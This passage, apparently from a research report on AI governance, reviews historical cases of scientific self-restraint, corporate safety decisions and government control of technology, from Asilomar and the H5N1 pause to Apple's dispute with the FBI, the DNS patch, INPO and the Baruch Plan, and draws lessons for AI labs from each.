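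The dates in his own study partly weaken the inference. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, even though its scientists had known many of the main ideas since 1943. The leaked ideas didn't eliminate the American lead because the Soviets were short of uranium and had to build an industry. Whether an AI lab could count on a similar delay depends on what puts it ahead. A lead that rests on enormous data centres might survive the loss of an idea. But somebody who stole a trained model would have the finished product, whereas a spy at Los Alamos couldn't carry away a bomb.

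Grace and Ord looked at secrecy against different rivals, so they can seem to disagree about whether it works. In Grace's case, Szilard was trying to keep results from German physicists who read journals, and Germany seems to have achieved little by spying. In Ord's, the Army faced a Soviet government that recruited people inside the project. A lab can learn more from Grace if it worries mainly about competitors reading its papers, and more from Ord if it worries about infiltration.

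Grace and Ord also used different evidence. Grace studied Szilard's campaign through primary and secondary sources and two interviews. These can show whom Szilard asked, who agreed and which papers stayed out of print, but not what German physicists would have done had they seen those papers. Ord relied heavily on Richard Rhodes's histories of the American and Soviet programmes, which let him say when a secret reached Moscow and what Soviet scientists did with it. That makes him the better guide to how secrecy fails. But his range of two months to two years covers only secrets that leaked, so it doesn't show how quickly a typical secret escapes.

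The corresponding action for a lab is to keep a breakthrough secret and rely on the head start. The comparison fails because a lab lacks the American government's legal power. The government could prosecute a scientist who gave away key details, and it ran the only bomb programme in the country. A lab's researchers can resign and join a competitor, taking much of what they know with them, which suggests that a lab's secrets would leak faster.

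### The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. After another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, Berg discussed them with colleagues and did not take that step.

Once the technique became easy, one scientist's caution was no longer enough. Grace (2015) describes the wider response in *The Asilomar Conference*. At a research conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer presented methods that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there were excited and alarmed. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and made their letter public. The academy formed a committee chaired by Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium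 on certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Some scientists objected, but Grace found that everyone complied.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 academic researchers attended, along with journalists and scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The meeting ended the moratorium about seven months after it began and replaced it with graded containment, in which scientists would estimate the risk of each kind of experiment and match the precautions to it. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories. Others were biological, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* mentions the development of organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory.

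The recommendations formed the basis of official American guidelines in July 1976. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, required its grantees to comply, and scientists with other funding followed the rules voluntarily. The guidelines grew looser as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter calling for the moratorium but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar, he and two other eminent biologists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' final document. Even supporters of the rules did not always want them applied to themselves. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* cites Berg's recollection that participants saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

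The dangers that prompted the Asilomar conference turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), and experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. The conference still improved general laboratory safety, and Grace found that it plausibly averted regulation and helped scientists get on better with the public.

Critics see that last effect as the real purpose. At least one participant warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. The organisers also left genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons off the agenda, though these worried many people outside the field. In the critics' view, the scientists gave up some experiments for a few months and in return kept the right to decide which risks counted. A defender could answer that the scientists handed the rules to a government agency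 that could cut off their grants, which they probably wouldn't have done to escape oversight. Both descriptions fit the record, and the dispute depends on whether society would have been better off with outside regulation, which Grace did not try to settle.

Blue and Hogan (2024) extend the criticism to AI. They argue that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, repeated problematic features of the original Asilomar meeting, where invited experts took charge of the rules. The Institute held an invitation-only conference, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and later called for a temporary pause in AI research.

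Following the Asilomar example, AI labs could pause one defined kind of work, such as training systems above a certain capability, until developers agree on precautions that increase with the risk. The comparison fails because the funding differs. A single public funder could turn the biologists' recommendations into grant conditions that most of them had to accept. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, who have no common rules and may well prefer whichever company moves faster.

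### The pause on H5N1 research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced an altered form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

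On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in both journals that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, which they could do without anyone's permission. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and scientists discuss how to do it safely.

Sixty days was too short for governments to write rules, so the researchers extended the pause. They ended it on 23 January 2013, just over a year after they announced it. By then several countries had set terms for continuing the work. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, still had to wait for American rules, which came the following month.

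The original results were published despite the pause. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and withdrew its objection, and both had appeared by the end of June. The argument over the research also continued. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for similar work on influenza and two coronaviruses. That pause lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the scientists' voluntary one.

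A lab could likewise announce a short pause and extend it until outsiders agreed on rules. The H5N1 case suggests that a pause's announced length is a poor guide to its actual length when ending it depends on governments. A lab that halted a training run halfway would lose more than Fouchier and Kawaoka did. They had finished the disputed experiments before they stopped, and they published them during the pause, so they kept the credit. The lab would have no finished model, and its competitors could use the time to overtake it.

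In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, whose DNA and proteins would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which related research should continue, since mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs. The signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and a distant prospect is much easier to give up than a working project, so the appeal remains largely untested in 2026.

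### Credit and revenue

The voluntary efforts each began in a field small enough for a few respected people to reach almost everyone whose cooperation they needed. The scientists held back particular experiments or results while continuing the rest of their work. Somebody who controlled publication or funding then enforced the restraint or replaced it with formal rules. Breit needed the journal editors, and the Asilomar guidelines got their force from the National Institutes of Health. During the Manhattan Project, the government could compel secrecy, but secrets still leaked.

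These cases are famous because scientists held back, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists do. Later researchers partly corrected for this by scoring Szilard and Asilomar against less familiar cases.

The scientists mostly had no commercial rivals. Where money was involved, it made restraint harder. Joliot published partly because he hoped to develop nuclear power, and his refusal to join the 1939 plan ended it. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their DNA technique in 1974, the year of the moratorium, but no industry had yet grown up around the technique, and companies attended Asilomar as guests of the academics who ran it.

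Scientists compete largely for credit, which they can still receive after a delay. The 1939 plan and Breit's committee both relied on this, because a physicist who kept quiet could still prove later that he had been first. A company, however, competes for customers, and it would not win them back by proving that its product was ready a year before its rival's. To persuade a company to wait, somebody would have to make its rivals wait too or compensate it for what it lost.

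Szilard thought it unfair to ask physicists who had not yet made their names to give up publications without compensation, and suggested a special fund to add to their salaries. The government committee he wrote to remained almost completely inactive.

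## Case histories of technology firms

Companies have sometimes risked or given up revenue for safety or principle, without compensation. Their options have ranged from leaving a country to letting other companies' engineers inspect a power plant.

### Google leaves Chinese search

Google opened a Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006 and censored its results as Chinese law required. Its executives argued that wider access to information outweighed their discomfort with censorship, and promised to reconsider if conditions changed. The service reached about a third of the Chinese market, behind its domestic rival Baidu, according to MacroPolo's *Will China Let Google Back in* (2018).

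In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China in which intruders stole its intellectual property. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, announced the company's response on 12 January 2010 in a post, which *Google's new approach to China* (Cameron, 2010) reproduces in full. Drummond wrote that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He said Google would stop censoring results on Google.cn and would ask the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine. He accepted that Google might have to close the site and perhaps its Chinese offices.

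When Chinese officials refused to change their position, Google stopped censoring its search results on 22 March and began sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept its research and sales staff on the mainland. In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), Drummond stressed that executives in the United States had made every decision and that nobody should hold the Chinese employees responsible. Any lab that plans to defy a government would also have to consider the safety of its staff in that country.

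Very few people had to agree to Google's decision on China. *What Google in China shows* (Smalera, 2010) reports that Sergey Brin, one of the two founders, overruled the chief executive, Eric Schmidt. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) summarises Ken Auletta's reporting that Larry Page, the other founder, sided with Brin. The founders' shares carried extra votes, so investors couldn't stop them.

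Commentators disagreed about Google's motive. Smalera credited Brin's convictions, since Brin had left the Soviet Union at six and saw echoes of it in China's surveillance of dissidents. A contributor to Fortune's *Is Google motivated by self interest or indignation* (2010) thought Google was acting out of "brazen self-interest", even if that coincided with doing the right thing. MacroPolo considers the hacking the primary motive. The hacking explains why Google acted after putting up with censorship for four years, but it explains the response less well, since a company that only wanted to protect its secrets could have improved its security and carried on censoring.

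ITIF, an American think tank, estimates that leaving China cost Google $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019. ITIF calls the figure conservative, but it is based on market shares, and Google might well have lost market share to Baidu if it had stayed.

China made no concessions to Google. *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (Index on Censorship, 2010) reported that officials threatened to revoke the company's licence in June 2010, and that Google replaced its automatic redirection to its Hong Kong site with a page that only linked there. The government eventually blocked almost all of Google's products. Chinese internet companies flourished without Google, although many American analysts had thought China needed Google more than the reverse.

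Google then nearly reversed its decision. In spring 2017 it started work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Most employees learned of the project from press reports in August 2018, and hundreds signed an open letter against it, months after a similar protest over a military AI contract. A Google vice-president told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Harding (2019), in *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, partly credits the employees for this outcome. A history ending in 2016 would have presented Google's earlier decision as a settled principle, but by 2018 its defenders were largely the staff.

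### Apple refuses the FBI

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone but couldn't unlock it. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes, but an iPhone can be set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to give the FBI "reasonable technical assistance", which included disabling an iPhone's erase feature, according to DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016). To comply, Apple would have had to write a new version of its operating system. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, refused the same day in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). He wrote that Apple had already given the FBI the data it held and advice from its engineers, but that the new software was "something we consider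 too dangerous to create" because anyone who obtained it could use it on other iPhones.

The legal dispute concerned the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The government argued that the Act covered an order to write software. In a motion quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple's lawyers replied that the Act did not let the government "conscript and commandeer" a company. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple (Choi, 2017).

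No court settled the question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it told the court that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Pym withdrew her order on 29 March and denied both sides' motions as moot, because nothing remained to decide. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) is a few lines long and doesn't mention the All Writs Act. JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) noted that a federal judge in New York had refused a similar request that winter. That decision did not bind judges elsewhere.

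Both sides' motives were disputed. Government lawyers accused Apple of protecting its brand. Cook said he was protecting customers. Apple sold its phones partly on their privacy, so both could be true. Some of Apple's supporters suspected that the FBI cared more about setting a legal precedent than about unlocking the phone. DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016) quotes a statement by the US attorney, Eileen Decker, that the government ended the case solely because a third party had helped it unlock the phone.

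Apple's refusal to build a backdoor into an iPhone for the FBI lasted six weeks. The company paid legal fees and drew some public anger, and the FBI got into the phone anyway. Afterwards Apple pointed out that it had never built the backdoor and that no court had set a dangerous precedent, according to Courthouse News (2016).

An AI lab could likewise contest an order to remove a model's safeguards. The Apple case shows that a company can refuse openly and that competitors may support it. But the case provides very little legal precedent, and the government decided when it ended, so a lab that wanted a ruling might not get one either.

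### Three promises about facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. Researchers had shown that some commercial systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and campaigners feared wrongful arrests. The companies worded their promises quite differently.

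IBM acted first, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, quotes Krishna as adding that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" using any such technology, including other vendors', for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The promise covered every kind of customer and had no end date. But IBM would still support its existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

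Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its system, Rekognition. It hoped that Congress would pass rules in that time. Other customers, including groups that searched for missing children, could keep using the system.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern the technology. Amazon had instead set a time limit on its promise.

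| | What the company stopped | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition | All new customers | No end stated |
| Amazon | Use of its facial recognition system | Police | One year |
| Microsoft | Sales of facial recognition | Police departments in the United States | A national law |

Amazon had set a one-year limit on its moratorium, so it had to decide again in public as the year ended with no federal law on facial recognition in place. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium until further notice. Microsoft had tied its commitment to the passage of a federal law, and because Congress had still not passed one by the end of 2024, the company didn't have to revisit its decision. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

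IBM's promise sounded the most sweeping, but it covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 the company won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was built for a specific purpose and not for mass surveillance. Critics thought it had broken its promise. Both readings are possible because Krishna's letter never defined "general purpose".

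IBM, Microsoft and Amazon didn't need anyone else's permission to make their promises about facial recognition. It is hard to measure how much they gave up, but IBM reportedly earned little from the product, and Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments. Amazon did have police customers. Specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police, so the promises changed who supplied the technology more than whether the police could get it.

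A lab could likewise withhold one capability from one class of customer, for instance by refusing to let police forces use a model to identify people. A deadline like Amazon's, which forced the company to revisit the question, is useful if the lab expects its view to change. A condition like Microsoft's protects better against a change of heart, as long as outsiders can tell whether it has been met. A lab that followed IBM's approach would need to define its terms.

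### DuPont backs limits on its own product

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if evidence showed they were harmful.

Smith (1998) describes how DuPont led the industry's resistance to CFC controls from 1975 to 1986, setting up an industry group for the purpose and publicly denying that the science justified cuts. Smith compares this with the behaviour of several oil companies over global warming. Then, between 1986 and 1988, as governments negotiated and ratified the Montreal Protocol, DuPont lobbied for a prompt, binding international agreement.

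The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise but that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

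Historians and campaigners still argue over what drove DuPont. Its early promise, which it eventually kept, suggests conscience, but a company acting mainly from conscience would probably have kept looking for a substitute. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, points out that the company suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office and the political pressure eased. In 1987, DuPont was still telling Congress that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation".

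Another explanation is that DuPont followed the science. The dates support this for March 1988, when the company reversed its position within days of the NASA panel's report. They support it less well for 1986, because nobody had yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had announced in 1985.

The remaining explanation is commercial. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's money in the air* that DuPont pursued its economic interests, influenced by the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets for substitutes.

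DuPont had known about some substitutes for CFCs for years before the change in 1986, so substitutes alone can't explain it. In a position statement that winter, DuPont (1986) reported that it had begun looking for them in the mid-1970s and had published its findings in 1980. Several compounds were environmentally safe and could do some of the jobs that CFCs did, but they cost more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs remained legal. A treaty would create demand for the substitutes. It would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which an American law would not, and this may be why the company objected so strongly to unilateral rules.

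Commercial interests seem to best explain DuPont's actions in 1986, and the NASA report then seems to have led the company to go further than it had planned. Some scholars would give the science more weight. Either way, the ozone layer benefited. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and says later revisions transformed it. Under those revisions, industrial countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996.

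DuPont could change its own position at any time, but only governments could make a treaty. An AI lab could similarly lobby for binding limits on its own products that also apply to its competitors. DuPont's example suggests looking at what the lab stands to gain. A lab with a safer product that costs more to run might sincerely want a rule that makes everyone adopt something similar, and the rule might be a good one, but the lab could also lobby for requirements that only it can meet.

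### The secret repair of the internet's naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as a bank's web address into the number of the computer that hosts the site. Internet providers run servers that look up these numbers and store them. In early 2008 a security researcher, Dan Kaminsky, found a practical way to plant false numbers on these servers, which could send customers who typed their bank's address to a thief's copy of the site.

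When a server requests an address, it attaches an identification number between 0 and 65,535 and accepts the first reply with the same number. An attacker can send forged replies and hope to match the number before the real answer arrives. Engineers had known this for years but didn't worry much, because after a failed attempt the server stored the real answer and the attacker had to wait for it to expire. Kaminsky realised that the attacker could avoid the wait by asking for a series of made-up names within a bank's domain. Each name allowed a new attempt, and one success could redirect the whole domain.

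Suppose the attacker gets 100 different guesses into each race. The chance of winning any one race is 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15 percent. After 1,000 races, which might take only minutes, the chance of having won at least once is

1 − (1 − 100/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The flaw was in the design of the Domain Name System (DNS), so every major supplier had it. Kaminsky explained it to Paul Vixie, a veteran DNS engineer, over a mobile phone in about 20 seconds. Vixie told him never to repeat it over an insecure line, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. According to Faber's *Responsible Disclosure* (2008), the first notices went to a small group on 19 March, and a meeting followed on 31 March. Linux Pro Magazine's *25C3* reports that about 15 experts from the leading software makers met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Cisco and the American government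 also sent people.

They chose a modest remedy in which servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, a kind of numbered channel, so that an attacker had to guess the port as well. With 64,000 ports, an attacker's chance of success after 1,000 races fell from 78 percent to about 1 in 42,000. The flaw remained, so a very persistent attacker could still succeed. But administrators could install the patch without breaking anything, and the group feared that they would ignore a fix that disrupted even a small share of websites. Random ports were also an old idea, so the patch gave few clues to the new attack.

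The companies released their patches together on 8 July 2008, just over three months after the meeting. Sophos, a security company, thought that nobody had really managed a joint release like it before.

Kaminsky announced the flaw that day but withheld the details, to give administrators a month to install the patch before he explained the attack at a conference. The details came out after 13 days, when other researchers had speculated about the flaw in public and one company briefly published an accurate description. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, considered a leak inevitable because too many people knew the secret and others were clever enough to work it out. Even so, *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (Jackson, 2008) reported that Kaminsky told his audience in August that a remarkable number of organisations had installed the patch.

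No company could have done this alone, because if Microsoft had patched early, attackers could have studied its patch and used what they learned against other companies' customers. Cooperating also required little of the companies. It took some engineers' time, and nobody lost a sale by waiting until July, which probably explains why competitors kept the secret so well.

AI labs could do the same when somebody finds a way past the safeguards of several models. They would tell one another privately and agree on a date to release their defences together. However, a flaw in a language model may have no patch. The DNS experts needed one simple change that worked on everybody's servers, whereas each lab might have to retrain its model separately, and might still not succeed.

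### Nuclear companies inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, many of the executives running American power companies had regarded a nuclear plant as much like one that burned coal. They watched its output and left the difficult daily work to others in the company, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. They learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every nuclear plant in the country.

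INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers on loan from other power companies to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching operators at work and comparing what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a company or close a plant, so its grades influenced companies partly through embarrassment. INPO reports to chief executives, who learned at a yearly meeting how each other's plants had done. An executive who had ignored an engineer's complaints for years might act after hearing his plant's poor grade in front of his peers.

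Nuclear power companies insured their plants jointly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which required its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. A careless company therefore paid higher premiums even before it had an accident, and the other companies had a financial reason to want honest grades because they shared the risk.

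The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed this system with its power to close plants. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. With the reactors idle, INPO's president took his criticisms to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. So INPO's pressure worked much better once a regulator had acted. Chemical companies had no comparable insurer backing Responsible Care, the safety programme that their American trade association adopted in 1988.

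In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of this transformation, Rees judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. American plants did become safer after 1979, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the Commission tightened its own rules over the same years. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages operators to speak frankly but means the public has to take the grades on trust.

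These companies barely competed with each other. Most held regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Georgia couldn't steal its customers. Oil companies do compete, and their inspectors might learn something valuable about a competitor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, argued that better government oversight would not be enough unless the industry transformed its safety culture. The chapter's title criticizes companies that treat safety knowledge as a trade secret.

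AI labs are more like the oil companies. They could lend engineers to a joint body that inspected each lab's security and testing, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would almost certainly learn things useful to OpenAI. A permanent staff with no ties to any lab would reduce the problem. The labs would also have to find a substitute for the shared insurer, perhaps by making a good grade a condition of insurance or of large contracts.

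### What one firm could do alone

Google, Apple and the three facial recognition companies acted on their own authority, and at Google the support of two founders was enough to decide the matter. A lab whose leaders have similar control could take any of these actions within weeks. But in each case others supplied much of what the firm had refused to provide. Chinese users turned to Baidu, police forces had other vendors, and the FBI found a third party to open the phone. A firm that acts alone can avoid taking part and can sometimes delay the outcome, but it rarely prevents it when other suppliers are willing and able.

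The DNS repair and INPO required nearly every important company to take part, because one absentee could have spoiled the result for all. DuPont needed governments to act, and gave up its product only once the treaty was set to restrict its competitors too. An AI lab worried about losing a race would probably find this last arrangement easiest to accept.

| Action | Trigger | Cost to the firm | Duration | Matching option for an AI lab |
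|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google stops censoring search in China | Hacking attack, December 2009 | Most of its Chinese search business | Since March 2010, though Google worked on a censored return from 2017 | Withdraw a model from a country whose government demands censorship or surveillance |
| Apple refuses to help unlock an iPhone | Court order, February 2016 | Legal fees and public criticism | Six weeks, with no ruling | Contest an order to remove a model's safeguards |
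| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit facial recognition | Protests over police violence, June 2020 | Apparently small for IBM and Microsoft; unclear for Amazon | Open-ended for IBM; one year, then open-ended, for Amazon; until a national law for Microsoft | Withhold one capability from one class of customer |
| DuPont supports limits on CFCs | Ozone hole and the threat of American regulation | A declining business, partly replaced by substitutes | From 1986 until production ended in the 1990s | Lobby for binding limits that also apply to competitors |
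| Software makers repair DNS together | Kaminsky's discovery, early 2008 | Engineers' time | Just over three months from meeting to patch; details leaked 13 days later | Share a flaw privately and release defences on the same day |
| Power companies inspect one another through INPO | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | Fees, staff on loan and exposure to criticism | Since 1979 | Join a body that inspects and grades every lab, with insurance or contracts at stake |

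## Case histories of governments controlling a technology

A government can take over an AI lab's buildings, declare its research secret or forbid it to sell abroad, which no competitor can do. Past cases show how officials used such powers and how companies responded. Some complied or bargained over terms, while others went to court, lobbied, published anyway or moved their work to another country. The American government is central to all five cases below, which is useful because most of the leading AI labs are American.

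### International control of atomic energy

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union on joint control of the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for such control made between then and June 1946.

The most detailed American proposal was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946). It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, the public administrator who led its consultants. Robert Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among the consultants. The report rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons and expressed doubt that inspectors could enforce one. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under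 the United Nations, control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every "dangerous" activity itself.

An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from these. Uranium mining was dangerous by this definition, even though a mine alone is not enough to build a bomb. Countries and companies could still do "safe" work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. Under licence, they could also generate power from "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would need elaborate treatment before anyone could use it in a bomb. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

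International ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's mining was for peaceful purposes. The consultants also wanted the Authority to do its own research, because people who only policed others would not understand new dangers. They expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed.

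Some of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, noted that nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice, and that uranium had turned up where no one in 1946 had expected it.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's proposal and changed it considerably. Representatives of mining companies lobbied him against international ownership. One executive warned that an international administration would upset wages and struggle to manage people of so many nationalities. Baruch's final plan did not require the Authority to own the mines, but it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because his advisers already disliked international ownership.

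Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian minister Evatt cabled home a passage from Baruch's speech suggesting that the United Nations could punish individuals too, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different offer.

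| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | The Authority runs them | Countries or companies can run them under the Authority's control | No international ownership |
| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| **American bombs** | Given up in stages after the Authority is set up | Given up in the last stage, long after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
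| **Violations** | Early warning, with plants spread among countries so that none gains an advantage | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws; the veto remains |

On 31 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Soviets said they objected because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further, although talks continued until 1949.

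Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch's plan would have failed for any of several reasons. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any sequence of steps left one of them vulnerable. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the Americans could have quit and kept the information. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

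Inspection was a problem whatever the sequence, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington that there was no secret bomb programme would also have learned where to attack Soviet plants. Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Stalin was building his own bomb.

A rival explanation is that the Baruch Plan failed more because of its terms. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, also conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal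 Report. If this explanation is right, a fairer plan might have succeeded.

Molotov had a point about Baruch's sequence, but Soviet records suggest that a fairer one would not have secured Soviet agreement. Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He did agree in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals, after Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising its absence. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. We can't tell from this how Stalin would have responded to an approach in 1944, before Hiroshima, as Bohr wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

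They treat the episode as a single observation and advise readers to learn from how people made decisions along the way, rather than from the outcome. The episode still shows that an unusual step is possible, because less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb had formally offered to give it up, on conditions. Some advocates of international control of AI cite this history. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for emerging technologies, while ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the Baruch Plan's failure as a reason to make it easier for countries to give up some sovereignty.

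Under either American plan, a company could have run safe activities under licence and lobbied over which activities counted as safe, as the mining companies did, but not owned a plant that made bomb material. AI labs would have much more to lose, and probably more influence, than companies had in 1946, when governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology.

### The American nuclear monopoly

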